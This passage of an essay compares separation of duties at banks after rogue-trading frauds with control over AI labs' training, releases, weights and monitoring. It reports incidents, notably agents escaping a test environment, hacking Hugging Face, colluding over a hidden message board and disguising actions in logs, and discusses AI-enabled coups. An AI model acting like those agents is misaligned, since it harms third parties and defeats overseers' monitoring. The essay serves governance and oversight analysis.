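or about 10 per cent. That is more than 300 times as high. The five checks do only twice as well as a single check with a 20 per cent failure rate.

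This comparison is slightly unfair because each check now misses 28 per cent of false trades instead of 20, but holding the figure at 20 hardly changes the result. Each check must then miss about 11 per cent in the cases where they work independently, and just over 10 per cent of false trades still get past them all. An auditor who tested the checks one at a time would find the same 20 per cent failure rate in both versions, and could not tell whether one false trade in 3,000 or one in ten was getting past them all.

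Adding more checks of the same sort does not help. With ten instead of five, about 10 per cent still gets through, because all ten rely on the trader's explanation. Adding one check to the original five that does not rely on it, such as a phone call to the supposed counterparty, cuts the figure to about 2 per cent, even if the call also fails one time in five.

Saltzer and Schroeder advised software designers to minimise mechanisms that all users share and depend on, since a fault in one can harm everybody. At Société Générale, the shared mechanism was Kerviel himself, who answered most of the 74 alerts that eleven different controls had raised.

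His record is also hard to reconcile with independent checks. If each of his 947 false offsets had carried a separate 1 per cent risk of exposing him, his chance of escaping detection would have been less than one in 10,000. With a risk of one in 1,000 each, it would still have been only about 39 per cent. He deleted many of those trades before they faced any real check, and a trader who becomes famous for surviving so long was probably lucky too. Even so, luck alone would not have got him past working, independent checks that many times.

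### Two officials in a laboratory

Experimenters can test whether adding a second person reduces corruption, at least among volunteers playing for small sums. The usual arrangement is the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree before an action goes ahead.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) recruited 192 people at the University of Munich to play a bribery game. One player, the briber, has 12 units of money, each worth five cents, and offers some of them to an official. The experimenter triples the offer. If the official accepts, she chooses whether to do the briber a favour, which gives the briber 16 units, costs her 4 and takes 24 from the public, represented by either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders. A bribe of 5 units and a favour in return leave the briber and the official with 23 units each instead of 12.

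A purely selfish official would keep the bribe and do nothing, so a briber who knows this should offer nothing. But in the experiment, the same people played ten rounds together, so they could build trust. The instructions also avoided mentioning bribery.

One official decided alone in some sessions, and two decided together in others. The two first chose separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

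Single officials completed 25 per cent of possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47 per cent when each official received the full tripled bribe, and 42 per cent when the two had to split it. If the two decided independently, a second official could only reduce corruption, because the chance that both agree is the product of their separate chances. On the simplest calculation, pairs would then have completed 25 per cent of 25 per cent, or about 6 per cent.

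The veto was weak in practice. Among pairs who each received the full bribe, the officials initially disagreed about the favour in 32 per cent of transactions, and the corrupt choice prevailed in 73 per cent of those disagreements. Among pairs who split the bribe, it prevailed in 53 per cent of disagreements. The officials' messages may explain this, because 56 per cent of the 132 statements Schikora sorted argued for a strategy to earn more from the briber, while about 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. One official wrote that without cooperation there would be no profit in the next rounds.

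This result rests on only 28 pairs of officials and partly reflects the design of the game. Corruption in the game requires the official not to take the money and cheat the briber, whereas a rogue trader does not need colleagues who are good at keeping secret bargains. Pairs may be better than single officials at keeping a profitable relationship going. They rewarded large bribes more often than single officials did, and seemed to reward small ones less often.

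Other experiments have produced different results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. Adding that person made no difference when the game was played once, but reduced bribes when it was repeated. Their game also included a chance of detection, which Schikora's did not. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student's seminar paper, Horten (2018) had pairs of officials deal with one briber and let only some of the pairs communicate. Communication had no significant effect, which casts some doubt on the idea that conversation corrupts officials, although an experiment this small could easily miss an effect.

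Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, tested whether two people would lie together when neither was bribing the other. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. A second player saw the report, then did the same. If the reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. Honest pairs should match about 17 per cent of the time, but these pairs reported matches about 82 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for people who rolled twice and reported alone. Pairs lied less when only one player could gain from it, whichever player that was.

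A later review by Leib and colleagues, *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), combined experiments with more than 10,000 participants. It found that people lied more when their partners did and as a task went on, and that joint dishonesty was greater when the financial rewards were higher.

### How far the experiments apply to a bank

The laboratory pairs and the banks' control staff both had the power to refuse and often failed to use it. Barings' treasury staff in London knew that the breakdown of Leeson's requests made no sense, and still paid. In the Munich experiment, the official who had first chosen the honest option usually gave way, though nobody could overrule her.

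The officials in Schikora's experiment knew what they were agreeing to and profited from it, whereas Barings' treasury staff did not know about Leeson's bets and gained nothing obvious from them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a trader and a colleague who share a bonus than about a trader and an independent back office. Like Weisel and Shalvi's results, it supports not tying control staff's pay to the trading profits they check.

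The two officials also did the same job with the same information. Separation of duties usually gives people different jobs and different sources, so that a settlement clerk receives a statement the trader has not handled. None of these experiments gave the second person such a statement, or let an honest official report the other to a superior. But the schemes at Allfirst and Société Générale ended when staff contacted somebody outside the bank and acted on the reply. Schikora's doubts about the four-eyes principle therefore apply more to joint decisions than to independent confirmation.

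The stakes were also small. The Munich volunteers earned an average of €14.37, and no official risked her job or prison. Kerviel asked for a €600,000 bonus for 2007. Larger rewards might make people more willing to collude, as the review by Leib and colleagues suggests, but the threat of prison might make them less willing. Laboratory volunteers, who are often students, also lack a professional's training and have no career to lose. It is hard to say whether these differences together make the experiments overstate or understate collusion in real workplaces.

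Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed in America have had to report serious weaknesses in their financial controls. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control*, examined 261 companies that disclosed one and found that a lack of segregation of duties was a common problem. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, found that companies that had disclosed weaknesses were more likely to have fraud revealed afterwards. The link came from company-wide weaknesses, not those confined to a single process.

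Neither result measures how much fraud divided duties prevent. Ge and McVay found that the companies with weaknesses tended to be smaller and less profitable. A small company may have too few staff to divide the work, and a struggling one has more reason to falsify its results, so undivided duties and fraud could occur together even if neither caused the other. Senior executives are also often behind false accounts, and they can order several departments to make the entries they want, whereas a trader in Kerviel's position has to persuade those departments.

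## Which AI lab jobs correspond to trading, settlement and risk control

Anyone who wants to apply the banks' controls to an AI lab must first work out which of its staff have jobs like those of traders, settlement clerks and risk managers. The answer depends on how the lab makes a model.

Researchers assemble a large amount of text and other data and start a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights to improve its predictions. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. During and after the run, staff run evaluations, which test what the model can do and what it refuses to do. If managers approve a release, customers usually reach the model through servers that the lab controls. The lab can also give the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that it receives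 before each conversation. Training takes so much computing power that someone has to decide which teams get it.

### The five tasks in a lab

| Task | At a bank | At an AI lab | Who commonly holds it at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | Make a trade | Start a training run, change training data or a system prompt, release a model, use the weights | Research leads and engineers; product managers for system prompts; executives for releases |
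| Record | Enter the trade in the books | Keep logs of who did what, and histories of changes to code, data and prompts | Infrastructure engineers, who run the systems; researchers, who describe their own changes |
| Confirm | Get the other party's agreement | Have people outside the team evaluate the model | Separate evaluation teams and outside testers |
| Pay | Send cash or securities | Allocate computing power | Infrastructure managers, within budgets that executives set |
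| Explain | Account for a discrepancy | Answer a monitoring alert or an incident query | The research lead or engineer answers; security, safety or risk staff decide whether to accept the answer |

Research leads broadly correspond to the front office. Evaluators and the managers who allocate computing power correspond roughly to the back office, and the staff who monitor for risks to the middle office. Job titles vary, and a small lab may give one person several of these jobs.

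Records may be more reliable at a lab than they were at Barings, where clerks typed in whatever prices Leeson gave them. Computers can log actions as they happen, and the log is good evidence as long as the people whose actions it records cannot alter it.

Paying for a run is a weaker control, because an infrastructure manager can see how many chips the run used and for how long, but not whether the data were what the research lead had described. Société Générale's payment staff faced the same limit when they paid the margin on Kerviel's futures.

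The match between confirming trades and evaluating models is the loosest, because a supposed counterparty either made a trade or did not, while an evaluator has to interpret a score. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives several reasons why evaluations can mislead: developers may never test for a particular ability, a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and future models might even learn to deceive their testers.

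### A team lead who chooses the tests

Suppose a team lead is preparing a new version of a model. She has 2,000 chips for three weeks and has promised a release date. Halfway through, she changes the training data to make the model more useful to programmers. The change works, but it also makes the model more likely to help people break into computers. Of 1,000 requests it should refuse, the new version complies with 80, up from 10 for the old one.

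The lab has eight sets of tests. The lead chooses five, leaving out the one that would reveal this problem, and truthfully writes in the release report that the model passed every test the team ran. She may not know about the problem, if she left out the other tests only because they were slow. The executives who approve the release have nothing to check her report against.

Like Leeson, she carries out the work, decides what counts as confirming it, and explains the result to her superiors. At Barings, a statement from the Singapore exchange listed the hidden account, but it went to clerks who worked for Leeson. At this lab, the change history shows the change to the data and anyone can run the missing test, but nobody outside the team has the job of checking.

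She has less power than Leeson in one respect, because she controls neither the logs nor the supply of computing power. Refusing to pay is the control that would most likely have saved Barings, but it would do little here, because she received all her computing time at the start, when there was nothing to question.

The engineers who know about the missing test also work for her. In Schuett's hypothetical example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Rusnak made the same threat to Allfirst's back office.

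Schuett wrote that the people who develop a model often also run the tests done at intervals during training. Before release, he noted, a separate team might run its own tests with prompts the developers have not seen. A lab can thus have Leeson's arrangement for most of a model's development and something closer to Société Générale's at the end. A model used only inside the lab may not have reached the separate tests. Gomez, Buick and colleagues write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that outside assessments also largely leave out the risks of such internal use.

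Now suppose the lab gives all the tests to a separate team. The evaluators run all eight sets, find the 80 harmful answers and ask the lead about them. She replies, plausibly, that they tested an early version and that she has since fixed the problem. If the evaluators record her answer and close the query, the lab releases the faulty model even though its organisation chart separates testing from development. Like Kerviel, she can end a check she does not control by supplying an explanation.

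The evaluators have an advantage over Société Générale's control staff, who often had no outside party to call. The evaluators can rerun the test on the version due for release and read the 80 answers themselves. To do this, they need to get the final version from someone other than the lead and have the authority to delay the release until they finish.

### Proposals to borrow controls from finance

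*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts for AI companies a risk management model that became popular with banks after the financial crisis. In its version, research leads, and above them the chief technology or scientific officer, manage the risks of what they build. Risk, legal and compliance staff help and challenge them. Internal auditors assess both groups and report to the board of directors, so they do not depend on the executives whose work they judge.

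The model does not fit neatly onto the five tasks, because it assigns responsibility for risks and not the power to carry out particular steps. A lab could adopt it and still let the team lead choose her own tests. But it does help settle who should question her. Schuett advised companies not to rely on their technical safety or ethics teams for this, because those teams rarely think of managing risk as their job. Société Générale's control staff took a similarly narrow view of their own job.

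There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which 96 per cent of financial institutions had adopted it, but he found no good study of whether it reduces risk. He also reports the criticism that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them, which fits the Kerviel case well.

Schuett's later article focuses on internal audit. A board's part-time directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. In his scheme, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. In the article's 2024 revision, he wrote that none of the developers of the most advanced models seemed to have an internal audit function.

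The banks' experience only partly supports this proposal. Barings, Allfirst and UBS all had internal auditors, but the auditors' checks were too shallow to stop the frauds. An auditor who only confirmed that a lab had a separate evaluation team would do no better. The auditor would need to pick some closed queries and find out whether anyone had verified the answers.

Since then, regulation has moved closer to what Schuett wanted. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code lets companies choose who does the assessment. They also found little evidence, as of December 2025, that assurance covered company-wide controls. Developers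 mostly paid for outside tests of particular models and for security certificates.

AI models are released too often for the usual audit schedule, a problem that banks' auditors did not face in the same form. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, while companies typically audit even high-risk areas only once a year. A yearly audit of one model would miss about two releases in three. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the gap between releases. Controls on access, logging and release approval change more slowly than models, so an audit of those controls stays useful for longer. Internal auditors are therefore better suited to checking whether the lab really divides the five tasks than to confirming each model.

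Auditors also need to understand the work, and few people know both AI and auditing. If a lab moves its own engineers into audit, they may judge controls they recently designed, unless the lab makes them wait first. Outside firms are more independent but need access to the lab's secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine a company's models, its governance and how it allocates computing hardware, because looking at only one of these can mislead. The audit would then cover the lab's equivalent of paying out funds at a bank. An auditor could compare the computing power each team used with the projects managers had approved, much as Barings' London staff could have compared Leeson's requests for margin with the positions he reported.

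*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much more extreme danger, that someone could use AI to seize power. People who wanted to seize power have always needed many others to help them, and some of those others might refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people. The danger would be greatest if the systems obeyed one person, or if someone had secretly trained them to. Among other remedies, the paper recommends that independent groups examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, that labs disclose how they use their computing power, and that several organisations have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. These remedies amount to separation of duties on a larger scale, with some of the checking done outside the company.

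### A hidden change presents no bill

A hidden change to a model doesn't create a daily demand for cash, as losses on futures do. New training data may take no more computing power than the data they replace, and a new system prompt costs almost nothing. Leeson's growing bets and Kerviel's expiring false trades gave their colleagues repeated chances to notice, but a model with a hidden fault can stay in use without the fault growing or having to be renewed.

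A lab can have someone outside the team regularly compare what it is running with the changes it has approved, and retest models already in use. The comparison shows changes that nobody approved, and the retest may show that an approved change did more than its description suggested.

The daily bill was also less effective at the banks than it sounds, since both kept paying without properly checking what the money supported. But Leeson's scheme would have ended even if nobody had ever checked it, because Barings was running out of money. A lab has no such backstop, so if its staff stop making their comparisons, no unpaid bill will expose the problem.

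### Nobody can recall copied weights

Once Société Générale knew about Kerviel's position, it could sell it, which made the loss final. A lab can likewise withdraw a model from its servers or restore an earlier system prompt. But it cannot withdraw weights that someone has copied or that it has published itself, as Schuett points out.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

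A bank can confirm a trade the next day because it can usually close a bad one at some price. Money that has left the bank may be gone for good, so a second person approves a payment before it is sent. Moving or publishing model weights should also need a second person's approval beforehand, because most evaluation and monitoring would come too late.

Labs can also give fewer people access to the weights, as the research organisation RAND recommended in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* repeats that advice. Fewer people could then steal the model, but there would also be fewer colleagues to notice what the remaining ones were doing with it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a small group with sole access. A lab can reduce the conflict between these two risks by separating the permissions to move the weights, use the model and read the logs. Very few people need to be able to move the weights.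 Many more can use the model under monitoring, and the people who read the logs need not be able to do either.

### One AI system may do the work and check it

At a bank, a trader and a clerk are two people, even if one bullies the other, but a lab may use one copy of an AI system to write the code for a training run and another copy to review it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the idea of an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access, to AI systems. It lists sabotage among the behaviours researchers have observed in models in research settings.

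Two copies of a model have the same weights, so whatever leads one to miss a fault will probably lead the other to miss it too, even if they have separate accounts and job titles. The earlier calculation, in which five controls that tended to fail together were little better than one, is especially relevant here.

A lab can use another developer's model as the reviewer, add programs that apply fixed rules, and have people check a sample of the work. None is a complete solution. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may make some of the same mistakes, and people cannot read everything that AI systems produce.

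An AI reviewer could read every log entry and count the queries about each team, giving it an overview that Société Générale's control staff lacked. But it should not have the final say on an explanation from another copy of itself.

### The person seeking power may run the firm

The banks' owners wanted the frauds stopped, and even Kerviel expected his managers to close his position if they saw it. At a lab, the chief executive might want the hidden change, and staff who discovered it would then be reporting it to someone who already knew.

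Internal audit is a weak defence here. Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. The auditors report to the board, but the board may not prevail over a chief executive. In 2023, some of OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive and then had to resign themselves.

Dividing the tasks still makes it harder for a chief executive to tamper with a model, because it would take one person to change the training data, another to approve the model and a third to ignore the logs. Any of them could refuse or tell somebody outside the firm. But executives can replace staff and rewrite the rules, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI systems could eventually replace the people who might refuse. Dividing tasks within the firm would then give less protection against the chief executive than against anyone else there.

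Some of the checks therefore have to be done by people the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a regulator or outside auditors with a legal right of access. Supervisors failed to prevent the losses at Barings and Société Générale, so outside checks are no guarantee, but the supervisors did not owe their jobs to the banks' managers.

The case for outside checks holds even if the possibility that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is remote, as a reader may reasonably think. An auditor with access to a lab's training records and test results could also discover that the team lead never ran the three sets of tests.

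## What AI labs' rules and incidents show about divided control

Some AI labs publish rules that divide control over their models. These rules show what a lab intends, but not whether staff follow them or a determined person could get around them. Incidents in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence on both points, although most public information about them comes from the labs involved.

### Rules for weights and releases

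In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced tighter security for its model weights. *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 controls, including "two-party authorization for model weight access". Under such a rule, an employee needs a second person's approval to get access.

Anthropic wrote in its fuller report on these measures that the first version "will almost certainly not be perfect". It aimed the controls mainly at capable non-state attackers, so it did not claim they would stop a foreign intelligence service.

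To judge whether the rule works, an outsider would need to know how many people can request access, who gives the second approval, whether the approver reports to the person asking, and how often the approver refuses. Labs publish very little of this. At Barings, London staff had to release the money Leeson requested, which also looked like a second approval on paper.

OpenAI's rules also divide the decision about which safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards for its most capable models. Senior leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

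The people who assess the risk are separate from the people who decide, but the deciders can overrule the assessors. Somebody has to make the final decision, and most companies would leave it to their executives. But executives also want the product released, which gives them a conflict of interest much like that of Allfirst's treasurer. At OpenAI, the board's committee is the main internal check on executives who reject a recommendation.

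Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, doubts that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is exercising the oversight that OpenAI promised to state attorneys general when it restructured. The group relied on public information, so it could not know what the board had asked in private.

A rule also has to cover the right models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. The model mainly responsible for OpenAI's most serious known incident, in July 2026, was a research prototype the company never intended to release.

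### A prompt change that skipped review

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa with users who had asked about other things, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company admitted that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

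xAI thus had a rule requiring review, and somebody got a new prompt into use without it. The company promised extra measures so that employees "can't modify the prompt" without review, in words that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also quotes. This suggests that until then at least one of them could. A stronger control would be software that refuses to load any prompt a second person has not approved.

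xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident with Grok that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Whatever xAI did in response did not prevent another incident three months later.

xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, and its statement does not show whether the change came from a junior engineer or from someone senior enough to waive the review. The difference matters, because a stricter review would stop the engineer but might not stop a person who could overrule the reviewer.

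xAI also started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that anyone could comment on changes. This gives outsiders something to check, but what they see is the text that xAI posts, which may not be the text its servers use. Someone independent would have to confirm that the two match.

Users quickly noticed the May change to Grok's prompt because the answers were so strange. A change that made its answers slightly more favorable to one politician might have stayed in place for months.

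### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to do well in the test, and no employee had planned this. But OpenAI's security staff had much the same job as the control staff at Société Générale, who had to notice an anomaly, find out what it meant and decide whether to stop it.

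OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's August technical report gives the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | Agents were still using such a board a month later |
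| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert led staff to the break-in | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
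| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and, the next day, connected its agents to the break-in |

Société Générale's staff accepted Kerviel's false explanations for the alerts. OpenAI's responders, by contrast, knew roughly what was happening when they decided on 27 June to let it continue. They had correctly worked out for themselves that agents were passing messages to each other and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. What they saw probably seemed less alarming because a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, much as arbitrage made Leeson's huge positions look normal.

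The information also did not reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. But when OpenAI repaired the damage in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the board existed. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed the tests to resume. The agents set up a new board the next day.

OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the intrusion by comparing its evidence with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the attack, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. Rusnak's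 and Kerviel's banks had also uncovered their frauds by checking with the supposed counterparties.

OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But it would be unfair to judge the June decision only by what followed, because outsiders do not know how many similar alerts its staff had looked into and rightly dismissed. The staff who handled Kerviel's 74 alerts are hard to judge for the same reason.

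OpenAI has since told its on-call teams that they are expected to pause an activity if its monitoring software raises a severe alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas they previously needed a reason to stop a test. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of default for computer systems in 1975. If the rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, the test should have stopped, because that alert was accurate.

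The company also says that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But such an alert might not have prevented it. The people who received the June alert had two weeks to act before the break-in and did not think they needed to.

### Who investigated OpenAI

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside lawyers and the experts they used, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It also invited two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company's report was 37 pages long and the research groups' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

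Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could say where OpenAI had removed something, and they stated that no unexplained removal was important to their conclusions.

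OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 agent transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, for a total of about 1,300. They checked the coverage by taking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each had come from. PwC did less checking at Société Générale, where it relied on the inspectors' work.

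However, their inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company had investigated, or what it planned to fix. It covers the agents in detail but explains very little about the staff. The published account of why the June test continued therefore comes from OpenAI itself, just as the fullest account of Kerviel's managers came from the bank that employed them.

Wijk and colleagues wrote that they did not want their report on OpenAI's agents to discourage labs from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call the report independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the investigators again.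 The concern about future access is real, but "in any sense" is too strong. The report describes about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacking another company, which an investigator controlled by OpenAI would be unlikely to emphasise.

An investigator with legal powers would not need a lab's invitation to examine its incidents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. This is an allegation, and a court may count the incidents differently. ITPro also reported that the break-in led to a wave of admissions about similar misbehaviour by AI models, including the hacking of an Australian government website. If the attorney general's figure is roughly right, most of the evidence about near misses and failed controls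 at OpenAI has not been public.

### When models check models

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. The figure does not show who approved that code. Two parties still have to agree if an engineer reads and understands each change before it is merged, but the second approval adds little if the reviewer is another copy of Claude, or an engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day without studying them. To judge the reviews, outsiders would need to know how often reviewers reject Claude's changes and how many faults they miss.

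Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. It disclosed this, and the ratings may be accurate. But the arrangement has the same weakness as Allfirst's use of rates from Rusnak's own computer, because the information comes from the party being checked. Outside researchers could test the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's scores.

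Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's claims in this area. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR's reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the public version of the report leaves out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. The risk report came out before May, so METR's review is not evidence for the figure on merged code.

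The Hugging Face inquiry provides some direct evidence of what happens when a model reviews transcripts from copies of itself. Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

The reviewing agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case an agent used stolen login details to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewing agent, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

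That is only one example, and the investigators found no sign that their reviewing agents had lied, though they were not confident they would have noticed a lie. A rival developer's model might have reviewed more strictly, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

A model can still be a useful check on another model. OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen and can block them. The tests in July ran without it. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it tested. OpenAI ran these experiments after it knew what the agents had done, so the results probably overstate how well the reviewer would have performed at the time. Still, checking a single action before it happens is easier and needs less judgment than summarising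 millions of words afterwards.

A harder problem for divided control is that an agent assigned to review another's work may collude with it. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Wijk and colleagues, some risked failing their own tasks to find information useful to the others. In Tirole's model of collusion, a worker has to pay a supervisor to keep quiet. These agents helped each other without payment, perhaps because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate on other tasks.

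The agents also tried to interfere with the records of their actions. They wrongly believed that an automated judge would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent disguised some of its actions as others. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. If agents can write to a lab's automatic logs, those logs lose much of their advantage over Barings' hand-typed books.

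### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Later that month the leading American labs signed a White House accord. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged in it to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

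The accord is voluntary. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it lets each company choose its own evaluator, and nobody had settled who should pay the evaluators, how much they should see or whom they should report to. An evaluator's independence depends on those terms, which each lab's agreements have to set.

Anthropic chose METR and in October began giving METR's researchers much the same access as employees. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, says they received laptops, office space and the company's internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to leave out specific information, such as sensitive customer data, and METR may tell readers that it has left something out. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio,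 for example, carries out narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners that supervisors station inside large banks. METR's access is similar, but it lacks the examiners' authority, because a bank cannot remove its examiners and METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR can probably meet this standard. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, and its policy is not to accept payment from labs for work like the Hugging Face inquiry.

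Anthropic also chose Accenture, a large consulting firm that is a less obvious fit. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the partners who sell to Anthropic would still prefer to keep the account.

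OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

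Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can suggest which employees they talk to, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, practicality or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unflattering. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

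These terms would have allowed some of the banks' failures. If Société Générale had chosen which employees its inspectors could interview, it might have excluded the accountant who did not understand Kerviel's explanation. Apollo's best protection is its right to tell the public what it could not examine, so that readers can discount its conclusions accordingly.

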